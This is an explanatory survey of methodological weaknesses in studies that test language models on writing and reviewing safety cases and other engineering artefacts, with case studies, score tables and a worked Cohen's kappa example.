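# Threats to validity when testing language models on small sets of expert-written engineering artefacts

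## What is tested, and what it means for a test to be valid

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to a written request. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether such models can do some of the writing and reviewing done by engineers who build cars, aircraft, medical devices and other systems that can hurt people. The structured documents involved, such as safety cases, hazard analyses and design models, are called *engineering artefacts*. The usual test compares the model's version of an artefact with one that an expert wrote. Experts have published few artefacts, so most tests use only a handful. The results can also depend on how the researchers phrased the request and which version of the model was in service at the time.

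### The documents and why few are public

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property its users need. A *safety case* is an assurance case which argues that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases largely because somebody outside the company has to approve the product. In the United Kingdom, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before they can enter service (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*). The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires a safety case that compiles the documents from the whole safety life cycle (Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*).

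A hazard analysis comes first because engineers need a list of hazards to argue that the system controls them. ISO 26262 prescribes hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers list the dangerous situations a malfunction could cause and rate how serious each one is. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and software give. Engineers look for unsafe control actions, such as a braking command that comes too late, and then work out what could lead to them.

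Design models describe how a system is built or how it behaves, in a notation with fixed rules. Common notations are the Unified Modeling Language (UML) for software and the Systems Modeling Language (SysML) for whole systems. Some models are formal enough for a tool to explore every reachable state and check that a stated property always holds. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, say that industry doesn't use formal models more because they require specialist expertise and take even experts a long time to write and maintain. Safety cases are just as laborious, which explains much of the interest in using language models for this work.

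Outsiders rarely see a complete safety case, partly because of its size and partly because of confidentiality. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). A safety case also details how a product could fail, and companies seldom want competitors to read that. Habli and colleagues list the lack of public examples and the inability to share data among the obstacles to finding out whether safety cases improve safety. Edge Case Research, the firm where Wagner and Carlan work, did publish the first nine levels of its argument for autonomous vehicles, saying that safety should not be a competitive advantage. But this is a template, and a finished case for a real vehicle would need far more.

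Researchers reuse assurance cases printed in earlier papers. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, assembled a collection from three earlier studies. The human-written part consists of 39 argument trees for drones, each covering a single requirement, and only seven cases that cover a whole product. Two of those seven average 11.5 elements and the other five average about 24, so any of them would fit on a page or two. The collection also includes 217 cases that a language model generated by imitating those seven.

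### A safety case with five nodes

Most of these studies use the *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which draws an assurance case as a tree of claims and evidence. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, sets out its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A *goal* is a claim. A *strategy* explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. A *solution* refers to an item of evidence, and a *context* gives information needed to interpret a claim or a strategy. The notation also has symbols for assumptions and justifications, which a very small case can omit.

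Take a factory press. The following case borrows some of the standard's sample wording:

- G1 (goal): The press is acceptably safe to operate.
- S1 (strategy): Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards.
- C1 (context): All identified system hazards. Here the list has one entry, H1: the press closes on the operator's hand.
- G2 (goal): The press cannot close while a hand is inside it.
- Sn1 (solution): Fault tree for hazard H1.

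A fault tree is a diagram that traces a harmful event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. When the argument is drawn, solid-headed arrows run from G1 to S1, from S1 to G2 and from G2 to Sn1, each meaning that the lower element supports the upper. A hollow-headed arrow from S1 to C1 marks C1 as context. Read from the bottom up, the argument is that the fault tree shows the press cannot close on a hand, this was the only hazard on the list, and so the press is acceptably safe.

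The five nodes follow the rules of the notation, but the argument may still be bad. For example, the press might also throw out metal fragments, a hazard nobody listed. A doubt like this about a claim or a step in the reasoning is called a *defeater*. SCSC warns that writing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish its truth, and a reader still has to judge whether the evidence is enough. A model that has learned the notation can therefore produce a well-formed diagram of an argument that has a gap.

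A second complication is that another competent engineer might structure the argument for the same press around the clauses of a machinery standard, and end up with different nodes and an equally good case. Researchers often call the expert's version the *ground truth*, but *reference case* is a better term because the expert's version is one of several good answers.

### How the usual study works

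*GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to have a model recreate published safety cases, and many of the studies follow much the same plan.

1. The researchers choose reference cases, nearly always from published papers. Yu and colleagues, whose models reviewed cases instead of writing them, searched Google Scholar for peer-reviewed papers with openly accessible cases and kept those that people had written by hand in GSN.
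2. They write a *prompt*, the text that goes into the model. It typically describes the system, explains what a safety case is and specifies the format of the answer. Researchers with several systems usually write a prompt template, in which the instructions stay fixed and the details of each system fill the gaps.
3. They run the model and collect its output. Models exchange text and not drawings, so the cases go in and come out as *structured prose*, a labelled list much like the one for the press.
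4. They score each output against the reference case. Human raters may mark it on a scale from "totally correct" to "incorrect", or a program may calculate how similar the two texts are. In some studies a second language model does the marking, in which case it acts as a *model judge*.
5. They generalise from the scores on these few cases to what language models can do for safety engineers.

Prompting can further reduce the number of reference cases available for testing. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) uses assurance cases for five systems and gives one of them to the model as a worked example. A case included in the prompt can no longer serve as a fair test.

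A *run* is one execution of one prompt on one model for one reference case. Sivakumar and colleagues ran each of four prompt versions four times on each of two reference cases, which makes 32 runs but covers only two systems. Readers judging how much a study can support should count runs and reference cases separately, because extra runs give information about the model's variability but not about other systems.

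Repeated runs are necessary because the same prompt can produce different text each time. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance enters the selection. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, but the output often still varies between runs. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that graphics processors introduce tiny rounding differences. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these differences can change which one is chosen, and the text that follows then changes too. Models that send each token through only some of their many sub-networks are more prone to this problem. Baltes and colleagues also point out that temperature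 0 can make the output worse, for example by making it repetitive.

Editing a prompt can change its wording, its prompting strategy, or both. *Prompt wording* is how the request is phrased and laid out, and changing it leaves the request's meaning and information the same. "Create a top-level safety case for the press in GSN format" and "Please write, in GSN, a top-level safety case for this press" differ only in wording. A *prompting strategy* is a choice about what the prompt supplies or asks for. For example, the researcher might add the list of hazards or a paragraph of facts about presses. *Zero-shot* prompting gives the model no worked example, *one-shot* gives one and *few-shot* gives several. *Chain-of-thought* prompting asks the model to work through the task in steps.

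Adding a hazard list to a prompt also changes its wording, length and layout. A study that tests each strategy in only one wording therefore cannot separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the wording.

### Four kinds of validity

A *threat to validity* is a reason why a study's conclusion might be wrong even though the researchers did what they reported. Software engineering researchers mostly sort these threats with a four-part framework from the textbook *Experimentation in Software Engineering*, by Claes Wohlin and co-authors. A typical study has at least one threat of each kind.

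*Construct validity* concerns whether a measurement captures what the researchers want to know. Suppose they want to know whether a generated safety case is good, and they measure its *cosine similarity* to a reference case. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A case for the press that mentions hands, hazards and fault trees will probably score close to the reference even if the model has attached the fault tree to the wrong goal, because the score reflects shared subject matter and very little of the argument's structure.

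*A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025) describes *internal validity* as the extent to which a design correctly identifies a causal relationship between variables. If scores rise after the researchers add facts about the system, the facts may be the cause, but so may the new wording or chance variation between runs. A high score may also come from *contamination*, which means that the reference case, or something close to it, was in the model's training data and the model is partly recalling it. Public reference cases always carry this risk. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), which takes all its examples from the public STPA handbook, acknowledges this risk in its own test.

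*External validity* concerns whether the findings hold outside the study. A result on cases with a dozen nodes may not hold for a 500-page case with hundreds of supporting documents, where much of the difficulty lies in keeping everything consistent. Sivakumar and colleagues list the modest size of their cases as a weakness under internal validity, but by the definitions here it belongs under external validity, because it casts doubt on how far the result extends, not on what caused it.

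*Conclusion validity* is about whether the data support the statistical inference. If one prompt averages half a point better than another on a five-point scale, over four runs each, running the same prompt eight times and splitting the outputs into two groups of four could produce a difference as large.

In *The Hidden Methodological Layer*, Gomes, Palomba and colleagues (2026) argue that frameworks like this one assume that a tool behaves the same way every time and that the researcher can see its settings. Language models violate both assumptions, so each of the three weaknesses that matter most for tests on small sets of artefacts appears in more than one column.

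| Threat | Construct | Internal | External | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The score describes the model together with one phrasing | A gain credited to a strategy may come from the new words | Working engineers will phrase requests in their own way | A single phrasing gives no idea of how widely scores scatter |
| Few reference cases | One expert's solution stands in for "good" | Little effect, unless the cases were in the training data | Small published cases may not resemble large confidential ones | Too few systems to tell a real difference from chance |
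| A changed or withdrawn model | Little effect | The model may change between the first run and the last | The finding may hold only for a version no longer in use | Nobody can collect more runs to settle a doubtful result |

The reference cases have problems with both external validity and conclusion validity, and these need different remedies. Adding ten more cases of a dozen nodes each would make the statistical conclusions considerably more reliable, but would provide almost no evidence of how a model performs on a real air traffic control system.

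### Repeating a test on a model that somebody else runs

Many of the studies use *hosted* models, which run on the provider's computers and are accessed over the internet. Researchers can request a model by snapshot or by alias. A *snapshot* is a dated version that the provider promises to keep fixed, such as gpt-4-0125-preview. An *alias* is a general name, such as gpt-4, which the provider can point at a new snapshot at any time. *Drift* is a change over time in how the model under a given name behaves. Providers eventually withdraw their models, and after this *retirement* nobody can use them.

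Researchers can record more than a model's name. OpenAI, for example, returns a *system fingerprint*, a code for the configuration that produced an answer. Baltes and colleagues explain that this code can show that something has changed, but researchers can't use it to restore the earlier configuration. Sivakumar and colleagues had less to record because they typed their prompts into the ChatGPT website, where users choose a product rather than a dated model version.

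This causes trouble for the two standard ways of checking a result, reproduction and replication. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines the terms. A result is *reproduced* when a different team obtains it with the same experimental set-up, which for computational work means using the original authors' artifacts. It is *replicated* when a different team obtains it with a different set-up, using artifacts they developed entirely on their own. An *artifact* in this sense is any digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated, such as software, scripts or data. ACM swapped the meanings of *reproduced* and *replicated* in May 2020, so older papers may use them the other way round.

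A test on a hosted model does not fit the definition of reproduction or replication well. The original team can share its reference cases, prompts, scoring scripts and outputs, but not the model. Reproduction requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions, and a second team that uses all the shared material and calls the same alias a year later may get a different model. If the second team writes new prompts and picks new reference cases, it comes closer to replication. However, it still depends on the same provider's model, which it did not develop, and any quirk or contamination in that model will affect both studies.

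ACM's full definitions also require agreement "with stated precision" on multiple trials. A study that reports one run per prompt states no precision, so a second team cannot tell whether a slightly different score counts as agreement.

Models with downloadable weights remove part of the difficulty, because researchers can name the exact file and its checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), and another team with suitable hardware can run it years later. Baltes and colleagues caution that even then, identical settings do not always give identical output. Once a provider retires a hosted model, even the original team cannot repeat its own measurement, a weaker standard that ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls *repeatability*. Anyone checking the result then has only the outputs that the team saved.

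## Case studies: asking a model to recreate published safety cases

Sivakumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to recreate two safety cases from published papers. The first has nine nodes and covers an X-ray machine, similar to an airport scanner, that can harm people nearby if it emits too much radiation. Its top goal is that the designers have eliminated all causes of overradiation, and the two goals below it concern the software and a timer interlock. The second has 14 nodes and covers a program that uses tyre noise, recorded by microphones on a car's wheels, to detect whether the road is dry. The car adjusts its chassis and powertrain controls based on the result, so wrongly classifying the road as dry is dangerous.

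The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt for each system. Every version named the system, defined a safety case and asked for a result in GSN. The first added nothing more, the second added facts about the system, the third added GSN syntax (the rules for connecting elements, with an example), and the fourth added both. Two graduate students and a faculty member scored the 32 outputs and met to settle their disagreements.

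Similarity and reasonability were each scored from 1 (best) to 5. *Similarity* is how correct the output is compared with the reference case. *Reasonability* is whether an element missing from the reference "could reasonably" have been in it. A program also calculated cosine similarity, for which higher is better. Each figure below is an average over four runs.

| Measure | System | Neither | Facts | Syntax | Both |
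|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (1 is best) | Tyre noise | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| | X-ray | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reasonability (1 is best) | Tyre noise | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| | X-ray | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Cosine (1 is identical) | Tyre noise | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| | X-ray | 0.867 | 0.902 | 0.817 | 0.895 |

Adding both facts and syntax to the prompt improved the tyre-noise score from 3.5 to 2.5. For the X-ray system, adding facts alone improved the score from 3.5 to 3.0, but adding syntax as well returned it to 3.5. The best prompt for the tyre-noise system was therefore among the worst for the X-ray system.

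Nearly all the average ratings are multiples of 0.25, which is what four whole-number scores would give, so a one-point change in one output's score shifts the average by 0.25. The half-point gain on the X-ray case amounts to two rating points across four outputs. The researchers published no figures for variation between the four runs. X-ray machines may need a different kind of prompt, but chance would explain the pattern equally well.

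Cosine similarity stayed between about 0.82 and 0.90 whatever the prompt contained. For tyre noise, the bare prompt had the highest cosine similarity but the worst scores from the raters. Sivakumar and colleagues give no cosine score for two unrelated safety cases, so readers can't tell whether 0.89 is high. Their discussion still describes GPT-4's output as, at best, 80 to 90 per cent structurally and semantically correct. That range matches the cosine scores, but the raters' average for similarity was only "moderately correct".

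The reasonability scores are better than the similarity scores, possibly because generic goals count as reasonable. In one run on the X-ray machine, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with all relevant safety standards, supported by certificates, training records and operation manuals. The researchers rightly count this as a valid addition, but nothing in it concerns radiation, so it would also be valid in the case for a forklift truck or a lift.

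The researchers tested only one wording of each version, and rewording alone might have changed a score by as much as the one-point gain for tyre noise. They also took the facts they gave the model from the same papers as the reference cases. A paper that describes a machine in order to present its safety case will mostly mention what the case needs, so those facts give the model part of the answer.

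### Filling in a template

Engineers often start from an *assurance case pattern*, a template that lays out the argument, with placeholders for the details of the system. A pattern might have a goal such as "{System} is secure against {threat}", with a note to repeat it for every threat. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, the researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, to fill in such patterns.

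The researchers started from 92 papers about safety case patterns and chose five that each printed both a pattern and a case built from it. The five systems are ACAS Xu, which keeps drones from colliding; BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle; an infusion pump; an instant messaging server; and a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One of the cases combines two patterns, so there are six patterns in all. The reference cases have between 23 and 27 nodes, and all five are partial. The researchers asked some of the developers for complete cases, mostly without success.

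The printed ACAS Xu reference showed only half of the filled-in pattern, so the researchers completed the rest by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu" in four nodes. They list this as a threat to validity because they could have made a mistake. A mistake seems unlikely in such a simple step, but the researchers did write part of the reference used to judge the model's output.

The prompts were designed more carefully than the X-ray and tyre-noise ones. Eight versions covered every combination of three optional parts: a worked example, facts about the system, and an explanation of GSN and patterns. All eight also contained the pattern itself, rewritten as formal statements, and the rules for reading them. A ninth version contained only the request. Each version was run five times on each model at temperature 1. The eye-disease case served as the worked example, which left four systems to score.

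Three programs compared each output with its reference. One calculated cosine similarity, and another calculated BLEU, which scores the short word sequences that two texts share. The third calculated what the researchers call an "exact match", but it gives partial credit to texts that nearly agree, so "near match" is more accurate. The version that did best overall had the example and the facts but no explanation of GSN, and two of the researchers then rated how reasonable its 40 outputs were. The table gives the scores by system and model, with ranges over the eight fuller prompts.

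| System | Model | Cosine, bare request | Cosine, fuller prompts | Near match, fuller prompts | Reasonability (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.74–0.85 | 2.0 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.52–0.83 | 2.3 |
| BlueROV2 | GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.59–0.92 | 0.65–0.80 | 2.8 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.07 | 0.53–0.90 | 0.58–0.81 | 3.0 |
| Infusion pump | GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.27–0.81 | 0.22–0.35 | 3.5 |
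| | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.11 | 0.27–0.57 | 0.21–0.32 | 3.3 |
| Messaging server | GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.54–0.71 | 0.10–0.28 | 2.7 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.13 | 0.50–0.66 | 0.07–0.14 | 3.6 |

GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo in 77 per cent of the comparisons, but the results depended more on the system than on the model. Both models came close to the reference safety case for ACAS Xu and fell far short for the infusion pump and the messaging server.

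The bare requests scored between 0.04 and 0.23 on cosine similarity, whereas GPT-4's lowest score for a bare prompt in the earlier experiment was 0.867. Differences between the models can hardly explain such a large gap. Sivakumar and colleagues used a language model called BERT to convert whole texts into numbers before comparing them, and a different conversion method probably explains most of the gap. Cosine similarity scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

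Most of the improvement over the bare request seems to come from the pattern. Given the pattern and its rules but no example, facts or explanation, GPT-4o scored 0.82 on near match for ACAS Xu, up from 0.04. The ACAS Xu pattern has 22 elements and the finished case has 24, so a model that copied the template and changed little would score well. The researchers don't report how the unfilled pattern scores against the reference, which would check for this. They discuss the effect of the formal rules, but all eight fuller prompts contained those rules, so the design can't isolate it.

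The researchers conclude that facts about the system raised scores on all three measures. Their cosine figures support this, at least for some systems. GPT-4o averaged about 0.77 on the infusion pump with the facts and 0.32 without them, while on ACAS Xu the facts made almost no difference. But GPT-4o's near-match score, averaged over the prompts, was no higher with the facts than without them for any of the four systems. The worked example didn't raise the near-match score either.

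They also replaced the randomly chosen worked example with each of the other cases in turn. GPT-4o's near-match score on BlueROV2 was 0.65 with the eye-disease case as the example and about 0.20 with any of the other three. On the messaging server, the eye-disease case was the worst example, giving a score of 0.10, while the others gave 0.28 or more. Changing the prompt version never moved GPT-4o's near-match score on any system by more than 0.18, so the choice of example could matter more than the prompt ingredients the experiment was designed to compare. The researchers swapped examples in only one of the eight prompt versions, so it is unknown whether the versions would rank the same with a different example.

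A similarity score falls when a model adds argument that the reference lacks, whether or not the addition is good. The BlueROV2 pattern allows one or more copies of a certain branch, and the reference has three, two of them left undeveloped. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one copy and produced 18 nodes in total. GPT-4o wrote all three, developed the two that the reference leaves undeveloped, and produced 42 nodes against the reference's 24.

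### Later studies and their reference cases

Later studies have not used more reference cases. Odu, Belle and Wang used one in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, and they wrote it themselves because no suitable case was public. Baidu Apollo is an open-source self-driving system, and their 38-node case covers the component that predicts where other road users will go. They asked GPT-4o to recreate the case five times with a bare request and five times with a full prompt that included the pattern, facts, rules and a worked example. Average cosine similarity was 0.21 for the bare request and 0.82 for the full prompt, and near match rose from 0.01 to 0.39.

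The full prompt included material that the researchers had produced while writing the reference case, such as their safety requirements, so the model had much of the same information as the human authors. The researchers also wanted to learn whether a model could outperform human experts. Scoring the model's case by its resemblance to the experts' case cannot show this, because a copy of the experts' case would get the highest score.

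In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a model search a small company's technical documents and write 70 assurance cases for one product, a wildfire monitor, to show that it meets seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They checked whether each item of evidence pointed to an actual document, and 307 of 356 did, but they did not use expert-written reference cases. They then trained a smaller model on the generated cases to judge whether one statement supports another. Its accuracy was 0.88 on statements from an outside auditor's records, but the test had at most 30 pairs of statements, all about the same product.

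Studies of design modelling use similar test cases. Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026), in *DTScribe*, had models read technical documents and write a formal description of a *digital twin*, a computer model that exchanges live data with a physical system. Their running example is a single incubator (a heated box), which already had a hand-built description. They could also check a description without a reference case, by using a reasoner (a program that looks for logical contradictions) to test whether it obeys the rules of its language. As with the GSN rules, a description can pass this check and still describe the incubator wrongly.

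Most of the OpenAI results would be hard to repeat. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from the ChatGPT website in April 2025, so the set-up behind the X-ray and tyre-noise scores no longer exists. The pattern researchers chose GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo partly because they expected reproducible results, but neither their article nor the Baidu Apollo one gives snapshot dates. A second team would have to rely on the model aliases, if OpenAI still offers them. Ikhwantri and colleagues and Fiter and colleagues avoided this problem by using models with downloadable weights. The OpenAI models all date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so their low scores are poor evidence of how a current model would perform on the same task.

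### The NASA review

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for scientific evidence for proposals to use language models in certification. They found 14 works, only three of which were conference papers. The others were workshop papers, preprints, theses and a position paper. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use. Eight of the 14 included a study of whether the idea worked.

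Researchers in four works quizzed the model on the notation. Before their main experiment, Sivakumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a quiz with 13 knowledge questions and six that asked for a small piece of GSN. Their two student raters gave GPT-4 an average of 1.44, where 1 was the best score, and the researchers called this an A. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals. GPT-4 still got some of them wrong. For example, it described assumptions and justifications as text in brackets, but both are ellipses in GSN.

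Critics also object that these tests confuse a safety argument with its diagram. Drawing a correct goal tree shows that a model knows the rules of the notation, which is a small part of arguing that an aircraft is safe.

Six of the eight studies were what Graydon and Lehman call replication checks, in which a model tries to approximate an existing human-written argument or list of defeaters. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and assessors judged that it had completely identified more than half of the defeaters on the human list. In another study, researchers faulted a model for not finding the "right number" of defeaters. Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number is, and experts disagree about that.

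Graydon and Lehman make two main criticisms of the replication checks. The examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might be reproducing them from memory. The examples were also small academic ones, and Graydon and Lehman doubt that they are worth replicating. Aviation standards for system safety, software and electronic hardware demand much that such examples leave out. Graydon and Lehman conclude that no evidence shows "an ability that generalizes to full safety arguments for any domain".

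The researchers had already conceded much of this. Sivakumar and colleagues called for tests on larger cases and said that engineers must stay involved. The pattern researchers recommended models for first drafts only. They also wrote of "remarkable proficiency" based on average reasonability ratings of 2.75 and 3.05, where 3 means "moderately reasonable". The criticism about size also applies to the Baidu Apollo case. Its 38 nodes cover one component, and the researchers skipped the analysis of later changes to the car because they had no driving data. The wildfire study comes closer to real conditions because it used a company's actual documents and an outside auditor's records, but its results for one product cannot be generalised to others.

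### Contamination

Sivakumar and colleagues do not mention contamination among their threats to validity, but the pattern researchers do, noting that both their models had a 2023 knowledge cut-off and that the reference cases were public before then. As a precaution, they rewrote the patterns as formal statements, a form they say the models had never seen. This disguises the input but not the expected output, because the models still wrote their cases in ordinary structured prose and the programs still compared them with the published text.

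The researchers' own figures give a better test. If GPT-4o had memorised the published cases, it might have recited some of them when asked for a case by the system's name. Its cosine scores for the five published systems were between 0.04 and 0.23. Given the same kind of bare request, it averaged 0.21 on the Baidu Apollo case, which the researchers wrote for their own experiment and which is very unlikely to have been in its training data. GPT-4o therefore did no visibly better on the published cases, which is moderately good evidence against word-for-word recall.

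A model that can't recreate a published safety case from a short prompt may still recall it from a fuller one. People who can't recite a poem can often continue it from the first line, and a pattern that contains most of a published argument may work as a similar cue for a model. A stronger design would use systems whose safety cases nobody has published and give the model everything except the expert's case. Odu and colleagues used such systems, but put much of their own preparatory work into the prompt.

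In these studies, the prompt probably leaked more of the answer than the training data did. For example, the facts for ACAS Xu end with an instruction to create one goal for each security threat, which is how the reference case is organised. GPT-4o matched that case about equally well without the facts, probably because the pattern contained the same structure. Researchers can remove this kind of leak without access to a model's training data by having someone who has not read the reference case write the system description.

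### Whether a close match is a good case

Replication checks also assume that the reference case is correct. The requirements behind the Baidu Apollo case show why this can be unsafe. One requires the component to predict the future positions of obstacles with an average error of no more than 0.001 metres. No trajectory predictor comes close to this, and typical errors over a few seconds are hundreds of times larger. The researchers also had no log of faults from real driving, so they assumed that none had occurred. Two of them reviewed the finished draft against nine criteria and gave it an average of 1.28, where 1 means "very high". A replication check would give a model a higher score for copying the millimetre requirement than for replacing it with an achievable one.

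Reasonability ratings were meant to fix this by giving credit for good elements that the reference lacks. In the pattern study, however, the raters were two of the researchers, and they judged whether an element could belong in the case, which is an easier standard than whether the argument holds. The compliance branch that GPT-4 added for the X-ray machine meets the easier standard but does not help show that the beam will stop on time.

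Defenders of these tools mostly argue about how to use them. Parasoft, which sells software testing tools and so has a commercial interest, replied to the NASA review that models can usefully draft safety documents as long as engineers restrict them to verifiable sources. The wildfire study partly tests this condition. Its model was told to ground its claims, but about 14 per cent of the evidence items had no link to any document. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the missing links as useful warnings of gaps in the documentation, and add that a link shows where a claim came from, not that the evidence is right.

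A speaker at a meeting of the Software Certification Consortium (2025) argued for using models to analyse assurance cases that people have already written, because these are large, informal and prone to error, and a model can analyse them cheaply. This use avoids some of the problems with replication checks, since a reviewer can decide whether each suspected flaw is real, but someone still has to find out how many flaws the model missed.

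The evidence is weakest on how models compare with people. Graydon and Lehman argue that a tool should do at least as well as alternatives such as printed patterns or checklists of common defeaters. They worry that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) notes that people don't have a good record either. He distinguishes cases that are good because their writers struggled with them from cases that are good despite the struggle. If the struggle makes a case good, a tool that removes it could make the result worse, which is close to the reviewers' view that the thinking is the hard part. Bloomfield advises that engineers should justify using AI for now, and says they may have to justify not using it in future.

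No team that scored models against reference cases also scored a person. Another competent engineer could have written a case for the X-ray machine from the same facts, and the same raters could have compared it with the published one. That engineer's case might have scored 1.5 for similarity, or 3.5, the same as GPT-4. Without a human score, nobody can tell how much of a model's shortfall is error and how much is the ordinary difference between two good answers.

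## Rating studies: do experts agree on what a good artefact is?

In the press example, a model might replace the expert's goal about the operator's hand with one which says that a light beam across the opening stops the press in time, and add a goal about flying metal fragments. A program can't decide whether the light-beam goal means the same as the expert's, because a light beam is only one way to protect a hand. Nor can it decide whether the fragments goal belongs in the case. Someone who knows presses has to judge both, so the generation studies also used human ratings of similarity and reasonability. These ratings are of little use unless another qualified person would give similar ones.

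Studies of defeaters show that a reference list from a single source can miss many good answers. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's defeaters with an expert-written list and found reasonable ones that the list lacked. Viger's talk *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025) described a trial in which eight practitioners used a model while developing assurance cases. About 23 per cent of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30 per cent only from the model.

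Deciding whether two defeaters match is easier than deciding whether one is good. Researchers usually measure agreement between two raters with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The raters in *CoDefeater* only had to match the model's output to the reference, and they reached a kappa of 0.81 after a round of discussion. Raters who had to judge quality agreed much less.

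### Two experts and 172 defeaters

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write defeaters for parts of two industrial safety cases. One case has 317 nodes and covers adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The other has 506 nodes and covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage by its own beam. Both cases are far larger than those in the generation studies.

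Each defeater has three parts: what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it matters. Reviewers scored each part 0 if it was missing or broke the rules, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One CERN defeater was that the argument relies entirely on a single system to detect beam loss. Reviewers gave it 2 for "what" and "where" but only 1 for "why", which was that a fault in that system could cause a failure. Another engineer might well have given the "why" a 2, since a single point of failure is a specific concern.

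The share of defeaters that were good depends on how quality is judged. About 52 per cent were concrete in all three parts, according to Viger, and about 5 per cent contained hallucinations that nobody could repair. The developers of the two safety cases confirmed only 25 per cent as reasonable doubts or real errors. In the trial, eight practitioners added about 32 per cent of the model's defeaters to their cases. The 0-to-2 scale mostly measures how specific a defeater is, and a specific defeater can still be wrong.

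*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) reanalysed the ratings from Viger and colleagues. It used two experts' scores for 172 defeaters, whereas Viger and colleagues mention three reviewers and count 171 defeaters. The kappas were low throughout.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control (75 defeaters) | CERN (97 defeaters) |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
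| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The experts agreed most about "where", which is close to a factual check on whether the defeater names a claim in the argument. They agreed least about "why", which takes the most engineering judgement.

### One kappa worked by hand

For the "why" parts of the cruise-control defeaters, the two experts (here A and B) gave these scores:

| | 0 (missing) | 1 (generic) | 2 (reasonable) |
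|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 19 | 55 |
| Expert B | 1 | 24 | 50 |

A and B gave the same score to 42 of the 75 defeaters, so the observed agreement is 0.56. To find the chance agreement, suppose that each expert had kept these proportions but handed out the scores at random. A gives a 2 to 73 per cent of the defeaters and B to 67 per cent, so both would give a 2 about 49 per cent of the time. Both would give a 1 about 8 per cent of the time, and both would almost never give a 0. The chance agreement is therefore about 0.57. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

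κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The experts agreed on more than half the defeaters, but this was no better than chance, partly because the scores are so skewed. Two people who both call most things reasonable will often agree by luck, and kappa corrects for that. If A and B had each used the three scores equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.33, and the same 42 matches would have given a kappa of 0.34. Kappas from studies with different mixes of good and bad outputs therefore aren't directly comparable.

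Skew is only part of the explanation. With the same totals, A and B could have agreed on 70 defeaters, which would have given a kappa of 0.84. The problem is in the scores of 1. A called 19 of the "why" parts generic and B called 24 generic, but the totals imply that they chose the same defeater only five or six times, and random choice would have produced about six. The experts agreed that most of the reasons were fine but not on which ones were weak, and the purpose of a review is to find the weak ones.

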